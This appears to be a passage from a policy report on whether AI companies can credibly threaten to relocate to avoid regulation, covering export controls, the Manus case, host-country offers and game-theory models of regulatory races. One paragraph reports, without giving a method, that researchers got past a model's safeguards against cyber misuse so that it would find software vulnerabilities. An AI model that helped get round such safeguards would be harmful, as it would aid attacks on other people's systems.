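A slow move is harder to judge. Blocking exports of existing chips would achieve little against a fast-growing company that puts all its new capacity abroad. The government would have to stop the company from buying new chips. It could do this because chip manufacturers depend on American technology, but it would be a much more aggressive step.

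Large data centres are also hard to hide. Trump's promise to stop American companies building them abroad suggests that a slow departure would attract attention well before it was finished. A company would be safest moving slowly while the government still regarded foreign data centres as ordinary business.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's AI models, the first time it had done so to an American company. The episode shows how fast the government can act and how a leading company responds, but it doesn't directly test Redwood Research's prediction because Anthropic wasn't trying to leave.

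Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model unless the company got a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company disagreed with the order but was complying. It argued that other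 public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the government should have the power to block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent legal process.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The other was a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never before used that rule to require a licence for foreigners of every nationality.

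The politics changed within a week. On 19 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* that Trump had praised the company's behaviour and hinted he might ease the restrictions. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government, arguing that it had exceeded its powers. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again.

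The department withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. Both models were available again on 1 July.

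In both statements, Anthropic bargained over the terms of staying in the United States and did not threaten to leave, although some Austrian politicians had offered it a new home. This fits Redwood Research's view that relocation gives a company little leverage over Washington. But it is weak evidence, because the dispute looked likely to end soon and Anthropic had little reason to consider such a drastic step.

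### What the order means for a company that wants to leave

Lawyers doubted the order mainly because it treated using a model over the internet as an export. Someone who sends a question to Fable never receives the model. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if those rules already covered it.

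A company that sent its weights abroad would have a weaker legal case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. If the US government could shut down access to two models on doubtful legal grounds, it could very likely stop a transfer of weights, where its legal grounds would be stronger, provided it knew in time.

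The doubtful part of the order matters more to a company that moves its researchers to Toronto and leaves its chips in Texas. The researchers would be using the models remotely, and many would be foreign nationals. If the Commerce Department can treat this remote use as an export, it can cut them off from their own work. Otherwise, this kind of partial move is much harder to stop.

The order also showed how exit controls can encourage people to leave. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For two weeks, this rule kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models. Rozenshtein warns that long-lasting controls on weights would make it very difficult for American companies to attract foreign researchers. Researchers who can't work on the models have little reason to stay in San Francisco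 and can easily leave.

The value of p can change over time and differ between companies. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the order as a sign of the administration's new willingness to control the industry, but the administration gave up that control in less than three weeks. The Department of War had also listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. A company on better terms with the president might face a smaller risk, at least for a while.

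### Manus

China has gone further than the United States by undoing the sale of a company that had already moved abroad. The company, Manus, makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as researching a subject and writing a report. Its founders developed it in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for a reported $2 billion.

China then restricted two of the co-founders from leaving the country, the Financial Times reported before the government ruled on the deal. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon separate from Meta and that it had to delete some data users had created since the sale, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent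 operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the company was independent again under its founders by early September.

The Manus case may mean that relocating no longer puts Chinese AI companies beyond their home government's reach. Manus had already moved its base to Singapore when Meta bought it, but China reversed the sale about four months later. If so, a threat to move gives these companies little leverage.

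The other reading is that Manus handled the move badly. China could restrict the founders' travel because they were in China. The sale to a large American company was also much more provocative than the office in Singapore had been. China does not seem to have intervened publicly when Manus first relocated, and Manus was still based in Singapore after the sale collapsed. A company that moved its founders and their families first, and did not sell itself to an American company soon afterwards, might have relocated successfully.

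Both readings have some merit, but the second leaves a company with fewer options than it seems to. Founders often move abroad to raise foreign money or sell to a foreign buyer. If they must give up such deals to relocate, they lose much of the benefit. Some may start abroad instead. For a well-known Chinese AI company, then, p is high for a move that ends in a foreign sale and less certain for a quieter one.

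The case also shows why L should include what happens to people. Manus was worth $500 million before Meta's offer, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). If a blocked sale only returned the owners to that position, the sale would have been worth trying even with a 90% chance of failure, because a 10% chance of gaining $1.5 billion is worth $150 million. The separation will have cost something, and it was still unclear in September who would own the company. But $150 million may not compensate a founder who can't leave the country.

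### Smaller companies

Governments are much less likely to stop a company from moving if they do not consider it important. The United States did not stop Meta's researchers in Paris from leaving to found Mistral, and it lets foreign companies hire American researchers. A start-up with 20 staff and rented chips could probably leave the country without the US government noticing.

European governments seem to have let even valuable start-ups go. No government is known to have blocked any of the 40 European companies worth at least $1 billion that moved to the United States. European countries do control exports of sensitive technology and can restrict foreign takeovers, so they would have some power to act if a company such as Mistral tried to leave. But they have no single law as broad as IEEPA and have shown little sign of wanting to keep companies by force.

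For these companies, p may be only a few per cent. It could rise as a company grows, so a founder thinking of leaving has a reason to go early.

### States and members of the EU

An American state cannot stop a company from moving to another state. It has no border controls and no power over exports, and the Constitution limits its ability to obstruct trade or travel between states. In 1868 the Supreme Court struck down Nevada's one-dollar tax on each person leaving the state by railway or stagecoach. The federal government has far more power, but little reason to use it when a company moves from California to Texas.

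EU members are in a similar position when a company moves within the EU. The treaties protect the movement of workers and capital and let companies set up in any member country. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Poland could not force a company to liquidate before moving its registered office to Luxembourg. A member country can tax the gains a company made before leaving, but it must let the company pay over several years if the move is within the EU.

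Such taxes belong in M, the cost of moving, because the company knows it will have to pay them. The same goes for tax breaks that an American state can reclaim when a company leaves early. Both make a move more expensive but leave p, the chance that the government blocks it, close to zero.

This makes threats against states more credible. With p at zero, the company in the first worked example would move if it could avoid more than 40% of the rule's cost, instead of 60%. Moving usually costs less too, partly because the company can keep its American banks and suppliers.

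States therefore have to rely mostly on limiting how much of their regulation a company can avoid by moving. They can do this by writing rules that cover everyone who does business in the state.

A state can occasionally negotiate a commitment it could not impose by law, as California did when OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there. OpenAI needed the state attorney general's consent to restructure because it was controlled by a charity, but most AI companies are not in that position.

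## Judge whether another country could take the company in

No country today offers everything a leading AI company would need if it left the United States: capital, power, customers, chips that Washington could not cut off, and some protection if Washington retaliated. A company that moves from California to Texas, by contrast, keeps its banks and chip suppliers and stays under the same federal laws.

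### Five things to look for

Capital is scarcest in the places that most want an AI industry. American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to KPMG figures reported by AsiaOne. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly ten times the EU's, but gives no source. Britain attracted $4.5 billion in 2024, about 4% of the American total, according to Stanford's AI Index. The Gulf states have large state funds, but a company can take their money without moving. MGX of Abu Dhabi and Singapore's state fund GIC both invested in Anthropic in February 2026, and the company stayed in San Francisco.

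None of the five destinations has a secure supply of chips, because American export rules apply to all of them. The EU has the best bargaining position, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would be a drastic way to protect one company. In June 2026 the United States invited the EU into a partnership to secure chip supplies, according to Mediafax's *Austria vrea să aducă în Europa una dintre cele mai puternice companii*. Joining might make Europe's supply steadier, but it would also give the EU a reason not to shelter a company that the United States wanted back.

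Sites with power are the next constraint. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, expects European capacity to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. It also lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 3.6 in Canada, which brings the total to about 33. The forecast for the whole world is about 370 gigawatts, so a developer that used a tenth of it, as OpenAI may have done at the end of 2025, would need 37, more than all of these places combined. The plans would grow if a leading company committed to a move, but Europe 2031 expects that even a European decision in 2026 to build much more would add most of the extra capacity in 2030 and 2031.

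A host country's market matters less than it seems to, because a company can sell in a country without moving there. The host's market becomes important only if the company's original home country closes its own market to the company. In that case the EU, with 450 million people, would be by far the best place to move.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest thing to find. Toma points out that a government needs to control only one critical input, such as chips or cloud computing, to keep its leverage over a company that has left. He estimates that American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market. Canada and Britain depend on the United States for trade and defence, and the Gulf states depend on it for military protection.

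Manus moved to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff, but China still undid the company's sale to Meta. AsiaOne had expected Beijing's leverage to be limited because Facebook and Instagram do not operate in China. Washington would have more leverage in a similar dispute, because almost any buyer or investor does business in the United States.

The scores in the table are rough judgements based on this evidence and on the time to power in each country.

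| Destination | Capital | Secure chips | Power and planned compute | Customers | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Fair | Weak, with some leverage through ASML | Fair: most of Europe's 21 GW, but slow to connect in Germany | Strong | Fair |
| UK | Fair | Weak | Weak: expensive power, at least one site above 0.5 GW | Fair | Weak |
| Canada | Fair | Weak | Strong: 3.6 GW announced | Fair | Weak |
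| Gulf states | Strong | Weak | Strong, war permitting: 8.5 GW announced in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Weak | Weak |
| Singapore | Fair | Weak | Weak: little land, and at least 0.3 GW of extra capacity planned in 2024 | Weak | Weak |

### Austria's letter

In late June 2026, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, asking her to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". American export controls still kept most foreigners from using Anthropic's best models at the time. Pröll offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values, according to The Telegraph India. He also argued that the company would attract talent and help Europe set standards, without replacing Europe's own AI companies.

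Pröll did not explain how this would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted that he could have meant a subsidiary, an arrangement to store data in Europe, an equity stake or something looser. The published accounts of the letter mention no sum of money, no site and no supply of chips or electricity. He offered two of the five things a company would need, capital and customers, and Anthropic already had European customers.

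He was also offering things Austria could not deliver alone. Only the EU as a whole could change the terms of access to its market, but earlier that month the European Commission had proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). It was far from clear that an American company with a new office in Vienna would count as European.

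The proposal got a cool reception. Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June, and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Two weeks earlier, Virkkunen had called Europe a "trusted partner" of the United States and asked for cooperation on powerful models. Trying to take one of America's leading AI companies would have made that cooperation harder. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the plan unrealistic because Anthropic was deeply patriotic and the Trump administration would probably retaliate. It acknowledged that the EU has a little leverage because American developers need European revenue to pay for training. In Norway, Knudsen also doubted that the idea was realistic in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (2026).

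The United States withdrew the controls on 30 June, which removed Anthropic's most urgent reason to consider the offer. Anthropic did not move, and the Commission does not appear to have taken the proposal further.

Austria's later decisions make it look like an unlikely host for a frontier developer. Vienna had hoped to build an AI gigafactory, a very large data centre with EU support, but Preusser (2026) reported in *Aus für AI-Gigafactory in Wien* that the city had given up the plan by 1 August. In September, after a dispute over a Google site in Kronstorf, the government announced environmental reviews for the largest data centres, according to Glösel (2026) in *Umweltprüfung für Mega-Rechenzentren*.

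Pröll had changed course by November. In a speech, he proposed a European community for computing power, modelled on the Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which countries would pool some of their capacity. For Austria he wanted data centres that were "small, green, decentralised" (News.at's *Pröll will Umgang mit KI in die Verfassung schreiben*). Such sites could serve users well enough but would not suit the largest training runs. Anthropic went public in a record flotation on the day of the speech, so by then it had little need of European capital either.

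### Britain's smaller offer

The British government had asked Anthropic for much less that spring, during the company's dispute with the Department of War. Officials drafted proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing in the city, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reportedly wrote to the company too.

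In April Anthropic announced a London office with room for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time. This was diversion, since Anthropic kept its headquarters and its American research. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) quotes Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House, who thought the dispute might have sped up the expansion, but that Britain's researchers and lower corporation tax could have brought it about within a few years anyway.

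Britain did well here because it asked for the part of the company that suited it. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it shelved its British data centre while hiring more people in London. A company can put researchers in London and chips in Abu Dhabi, so a country can attract one part of a company without being a plausible home for all of it.

### How often a subsidy changes the decision

Wilkinson's doubt about London applies to most subsidies, because a government can rarely tell whether a company would have come without one. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of tax breaks and grants that American states and cities give to individual companies. Each estimate is the percentage of subsidised companies that would have decided differently without the subsidy. He concluded that typical incentives change the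 decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them.

The range is wide because many of the studies are biased, and Bartik sorted them by the likely direction of the bias. Most estimates came from studies that probably exaggerate the effect of subsidies, and their median was 23.5%. Studies that probably understate it had a median of zero, and those with no obvious bias had a median of 3.4%. The overall median was 12.7%.

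If incentives sway 3.4% of the companies that receive them, a government pays about 29 companies for each one it sways, compared with about eight at 12.7%. According to Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, the average package costs more than it is worth at the lower rate and does slightly better than break even at the higher one. The 3.4% deserves more weight than the overall median, which mostly reflects how many exaggerated estimates researchers have published.

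Tax breaks for data centres could well influence where companies build more than the typical incentive does. In the Carnegie model, losing them costs a site as much as a seven-month delay, which could easily determine which of two states with similar land and electricity a company chooses.

Virginia has the longest record. It began exempting data centres from sales tax in 2010, and its northern counties now hold 13% of the world's data-centre capacity. The exemption was not the only cause, as the Cooper Center, a research centre at the University of Virginia, also credits the area's fibre network, cheap and reliable power, available land and nearby customers. *JLARC and the Virginia Cloud*, published by Bacon's Rebellion, offers some evidence that the exemption mattered, reporting that companies had been choosing North Carolina for their data centres before Virginia broadened its exemption.

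JLARC, the legislature's auditor, ranks the exemption second among Virginia's incentives, with $6.10 of labour income for every dollar of tax given up (Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026)). That income goes mostly to workers, and the state gets back only the tax on it. The exemption was also ranked against weak incentives. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* found that another tax break, for manufacturers, had not increased employment.

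An exemption also becomes less attractive to companies once other states copy it. By one count in *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), 36 states have laws authorising tax incentives for data centres. A state may lose projects if it has no such incentives, but offering them gives it little advantage over the other states that do.

Bartik's evidence comes from within one country. Subsidies of the same size probably sway fewer companies choosing between countries, where differences in law, power and security are larger. A Gulf government could offer far more than an American state, but the company would have to decide whether to believe the offer.

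### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described the problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a mining company digs a mine, it can choose among countries, and governments offer it good terms. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become obsolete once the company has spent its money.

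Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build and will earn $130 million over its life, after running costs. Before construction, the host government can take at most $30 million in tax, or the company will not come. After construction, the company could recover only $40 million by selling the chips and leaving. The government can now take up to $90 million before the company would do better by leaving.

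The host's promise of low taxes therefore has to be credible in the same sense as the company's threat to leave. If the company expects the government to take more than $30 million, it won't build, and the government loses the revenue it would have gladly collected at the lower rate. A threat to move to a country whose promise isn't credible is weak, however generous the offer.

Vernon's argument applies less strongly to AI than to mining. A data centre's operator has to replace the chips every few years and can put the next set somewhere else. Researchers can leave a country even faster. A host government can therefore go back on an offer to a data centre's owner more easily than on an offer to a research office.

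Stable governments reopen their terms too. Virginia's tax exemption for data centers was due to last until 2035, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*, but in 2026 the state senate proposed ending it from 2027, and senators held up the budget over it. The industry's growth had made the exemption expensive. It accounted for more than half of the state's economic development spending over ten years, and five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group. The senate expected to raise more than $1.9 billion over two years by ending it.

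The European Commission can also undo a promise that an EU host country would have kept. In 2016 it ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages and ordered Ireland to recover €13 billion from the company. Ireland and Apple both fought the order and lost in 2024. An Austrian promise of tax relief or cheap capital for Anthropic would have had to satisfy the same state aid rules.

### What would make a host's promise firmer

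An investment treaty lets a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration for breaking certain promises. This makes it more expensive for the government to go back on a deal, but arbitration takes years and usually ends in compensation, which is little help to a company that has already lost to its competitors. Governments can also refuse to pay. Spain cut the subsidies it had promised to solar plants, lost a series of arbitration cases and left many of the awards unpaid for years. Treaties also tend to leave governments room to regulate for public safety, and a new AI safety rule would probably qualify.

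Investing in stages gives the host government a reason to keep its promises. The company builds a quarter of the site, waits to see whether the government keeps its word, and then builds the next quarter. This incentive ends with the last stage, because the government has nothing further to lose once the company has finished building. Replacing the chips every few years helps, since there is then always another investment to come. But a company in a close race may not have time to build in stages, and the government of the country it is leaving would have to tolerate it until the last stage was ready.

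Shared ownership makes the host government bear part of any damage it does. If a state fund owns 30% of a data centre, each extra dollar of tax on the data centre costs the fund 30 cents, so the government gains only 70 cents. This reduces the government's incentive to raise the tax but doesn't remove it. A state that owns part of an AI company may also ask for influence over its models, and the US government would be more likely to block a move that gave a foreign government such a stake.

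Plans for shared ownership can change before construction starts. According to APA-OTS's *Herr Nepp, Wien ist nicht Brüssel* (2026), Vienna's deputy mayor, Barbara Novak, complained that public co-ownership had a much larger role in the original plan for the gigafactory than in the EU's final call for bids.

### Threats that have a destination

A threat to move a whole frontier company out of the United States is not credible, because none of the five destinations could offer the chips, protection or capacity it would need. More money from the host country would not fix this. Washington's approval could make the move believable, but the company could then no longer use the threat to put much pressure on Washington.

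Building the next data centre abroad requires much less than moving the whole company. The company needs power, money and permission to import the chips. The Gulf states and Canada can supply the power and money for a limited number of sites. If the company rents the data centre, the building's owner bears most of the risk that the host government will break its promises, so the obsolescing bargain deters the company less.

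European companies have a better place to go than American ones, because the United States has the capital and compute that Europe lacks and controls its own chip exports. A threat by a company like Mistral to move to America is therefore more credible than a threat by OpenAI to move to Europe, even though Mistral might lose some of its French staff and the French government's support. Within the United States, a company that wants to build outside California or Virginia can choose among dozens of states that already offer it tax breaks. A state that it threatens to leave can be fairly sure that the company has somewhere to go, and should ask how much of the company would move.

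## Work out how the predicted race changes when moving is costly

Threats to leave a state are more credible than threats to leave the United States, so predictions about how governments will set AI rules should differ between the state and national levels. The race models discussed earlier assume that competitors can't move, and the standard model of tax competition assumes that capital can move at no cost, so neither fits a company for which moving is possible but costly.

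### Two governments and two companies

The small example below is an original illustration with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and it comes from no published model.

Two governments each set a safety standard s between 0 (no requirements) and 1 (the strictest useful standard). A government gains B(2s − s²) from its own standard, which rises from 0 at s = 0 to B at s = 1. Early increases in s add the most, so s = 0.5 already gives three quarters of B. The government also gains H, in jobs and taxes, for each company it hosts. Each government starts with one company.

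Following a standard costs a company c per unit, and moving costs it m. The company therefore moves if the gap between its own country's standard and the other's is more than m/c, written μ. If moving costs $20 million and the full standard costs $100 million more than no standard, μ is 0.2.

Suppose both governments hold s = 1, and one considers undercutting the other:

- To attract the other country's company, it must lower its standard to just below 1 − μ.
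- Lowering the standard from 1 to s costs it B − B(2s − s²), which equals B(1 − s)². At s = 1 − μ, this is Bμ².
- The second company brings it H.

Undercutting fails to pay when Bμ² is at least H, which means that both governments will keep the full standard if

μ ≥ √(H/B).

They will also keep it if μ is at least 1, however valuable the companies are, because two standards can never differ by more than 1.

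With B = 16 and H = 4, the threshold for μ is 0.5. At μ = 0.2, a government that undercuts loses 0.64 and gains 4, so high standards collapse. At μ = 0.6, it would lose 5.76 to gain the same 4, so neither government would undercut.

Even at μ = 0.2 the standards don't fall to zero, because each further cut does more harm than the last. Once the other country's standard is below about 0.69, a government does better to raise its own. It keeps its company as long as the gap between the two standards stays within 0.2. When both standards are high again, a government gains by undercutting the other. At any pair of standards, at least one government would want to change its own, so a low moving cost makes the standards unstable here, whereas Janeba's harshest case produced a tax of zero.

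### What makes undercutting unprofitable

In the terms of the earlier test, m is the cost of the move minus the host's subsidy, plus the expected penalty, or M − S + pL. If a share a of c is avoidable, μ is m/(ac).

A government can therefore raise μ without making moves more expensive. Suppose μ is 0.2 when a company can escape the whole rule by leaving. If the governments rewrite their rules to cover everyone who sells in the market, and moving then avoids only 40% of the cost of the rules, μ rises to 0.5 and the high standards hold.

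The first company in the earlier test would have moved, at an expected cost of $60 million, to avoid 80% of a rule's $100 million cost, so its μ is 60/80, or 0.75. Its threat is credible if some country already has a standard below 0.25. But a government that starts at 1 would give up 9 by cutting its standard enough to attract the company, and would gain only 4. It would make that cut only if it valued the full standard at less than about 7, instead of 16. A credible threat against one country therefore need not start a race to the bottom among countries that care about safety.

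Because μ is much lower for a new data centre than for an established laboratory, two countries might undercut each other's taxes on data centres while keeping strict rules on how developers test their models. American states have even more reason to undercut one another because they cannot block a move.

### Strict rules can cost something even if nobody can leave

Now suppose that no company can move. Without displacement, both governments would choose s = 1. To model displacement, let a government lose D, in customers and technical lead, for each unit by which its standard exceeds its rival's.

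If the rival has no standard at all, the government gets B(2s − s²) − Ds. Raising s slightly adds 2B(1 − s) in safety and costs D in lost ground, so the government stops when the two are equal:

s = 1 − D/(2B), or 0 if that is negative.

With B = 16 and D = 16, its best standard is 0.5 against any rival whose standard is below 0.5.

A government's best response to a stricter rival depends on whether the laxer country gains what the stricter one loses. If it gains nothing, a government facing a rival at the full standard of 1 will match it, and both can keep that standard. If it gains everything the stricter country loses, each government chooses 0.5 whatever the other does. Each then gets 12 instead of the 16 it would get if both held the full standard, even though companies cannot move.

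So a false relocation threat does not show that strict rules are free of competitive cost.

Displacement also needs different remedies from relocation. Applying a rule to everyone who sells in the country counters a relocation threat and protects domestic companies from loosely regulated competitors in the home market, but it doesn't protect their sales in other countries or their lead in research. To protect those, a government would need an agreement with the rival country or some way to slow it down.

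### Does regulation hand the lead to China?

The claim that regulation hands the lead to China is about displacement, since nobody seriously expects OpenAI to move to Beijing. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that President Trump made this claim repeatedly in September 2026, posting that whoever wins AI "WINS" and telling the United Nations that he rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

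Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He calls for AI companies to slow down, but he thinks democracies can slow only by as much as they lead. Beyond that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar case against a moratorium on superintelligence from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute pointed out that shortly after prominent researchers called for the ban, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

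These arguments apply even if no company moves. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the Americans could lose a lead of several months within a year, and the new leader might gain military or commercial advantages that are hard to reverse. In the example, D would be large.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri replies that the lead would not last even without regulation. On a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China throughout. Abiri concludes that countries that abandon safety rules accept permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

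He also doubts that rules slow companies down much. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that gave them fixed deadlines and more money. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. China regulates too, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it.

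Finally, Abiri argues that racing makes a country less safe, because rivals soon obtain whatever dangerous capabilities the leader develops. In the formula, this raises B, the value of the standard, while his other points lower D. If D were 4 instead of 16, the government's best standard would be 0.875.

The point about short leads is the weakest answer to Amodei. If leads last only months, a small slowdown could erase one. Abiri's conclusion follows only if being ahead for a few months brings no decisive advantage, which the other side disputes. The evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries, and Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. American banking reforms after the financial crisis raised costs by more than $50 billion a year. Chinese approvals have also become faster, with most leading models now approved within weeks.

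### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

Newer work estimates the size of the loss. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American frontier, and argues they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. It calls this learning "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies train on American models' answers, buy specialised training data after the price has dropped, and copy methods others have already tested.

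The estimate is based on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if past trends hold. IFP estimates that Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation. There is little direct evidence of distillation's effect, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several months.

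Drafting means that a slower leader also slows its followers. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months for testing, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that the real gap between them would stay about the same or widen.

Limits on compute would delay the United States more, but probably less than people expect, because each step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, accounts for 13 months of lead, each doubling accounts for just over three, so halving American compute would cause a delay of roughly three months. (This simple calculation is not ChinaTalk's.) Gan's race model gives a similar delay, about four months, for halving the compute that a laboratory spends on research. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the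 American lead but probably not eliminate it.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the amount of data that copiers can collect by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow, but a US slowdown would do less to hold China back, so the United States would lose more of its lead with each month of delay. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will work completely, partly because anyone using an AI coding tool can still see and record what it does.

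Most proposed rules would slow developers much less than halving their compute would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. This is a guess by a writer sympathetic to those demands, but even an effect several times larger would be small compared with a lead measured in multiples of compute.

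A better measurement of the lead may not settle the argument, because a government that hasn't decided how large a lead it needs can always conclude that its lead is too small. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks many of them worry about Chinese strengths, such as plentiful electricity, that do little for frontier models while chips are scarce.

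The United States also has a reason to want more than a narrow lead. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A slowdown that used up most of the American lead could therefore make both countries less willing to pause, even if the United States stayed slightly ahead.

How much a country gains by acting alone depends on the danger. *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) compares AI rules with pollution laws. Nobody told the United States to wait for China before cleaning up its own air, because Americans got the benefit directly. The same is true of rules that protect American children from chatbots. For a disaster that could start in any country, one country's standard removes only part of the danger, so B is smaller. With D at 16, lowering B from 16 to 10 lowers the government's best standard from 0.5 to 0.2. The China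 argument is therefore weakest against rules on local harms and strongest against rules on global catastrophe, for which an agreement would be worth most.

### Founders who start abroad

The example treats the number of companies as fixed. Exit controls raise the cost of leaving and so raise μ, but founders can avoid the controls by never setting up in the country.

Suppose a founder would get $5 million in grants and cheaper staff by starting at home. She thinks there is a 20% chance that she will later want to leave, which would cost $10 million. The expected cost of leaving is $2 million, so she starts at home. Now suppose that before she decides, the government announces controls that add a 50% chance of losing $40 million to any departure. Leaving would then cost $30 million on average, which raises her expected cost to $6 million, more than she gains by starting at home. She does better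 to start abroad, provided that leaving would still be worth the higher cost if she later wanted to go. The controls therefore make new companies less likely to start in the country, although they also make existing ones more likely to stay.

Reports on China's intervention in Meta's purchase of Manus fit this reasoning. *China's Probe of Meta's Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling*, by Yang and Osawa, reports that the investigation alone led some start-ups to consider leaving or shifting operations to Singapore. After China ordered the companies to undo the deal, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expected founders to leave earlier than they had planned. "If they don't leave China in time, they might never leave," he said in The Straits Times' *What China's blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*.

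The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September 2026 China had tightened its controls, requiring the spouses and children of some AI executives to get approval for foreign trips. In December, Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* described founders who arrived in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese grants to build outside the country from the start. Several recent arrivals named the family restrictions as a reason not to go back.

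None of these reports includes a count of the founders who have left, and advisers and investors in Singapore benefit when more founders come. The controls have also had the opposite effect on some companies. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, and the Chinese AI companies StepFun and DeepRoute.ai considered replacing their foreign holding companies with Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. China's securities regulator had signalled that companies registered abroad might find it harder to get approval to go public.

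What a founder wants from each country may explain the difference. A company that plans to raise money in China has good reason to move its legal home there, while one that wants American money has reason to leave early. Hindustan Times reported that the heads of one Singapore-registered company thought it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. Most of its engineering still takes place in Chengdu, so China has lost the registration and probably some tax but has kept much of the work.

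Other companies split in two. The Chinese-born billionaire Chen Tianqiao stopped his AI company, MiroMind, from sharing code and information between its Chinese and foreign businesses after officials warned him about transferring technology abroad. He compared this to cutting off one's own limbs, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up*. Such a company can keep operating in both places, but researchers on one side can no longer build on the other side's work.

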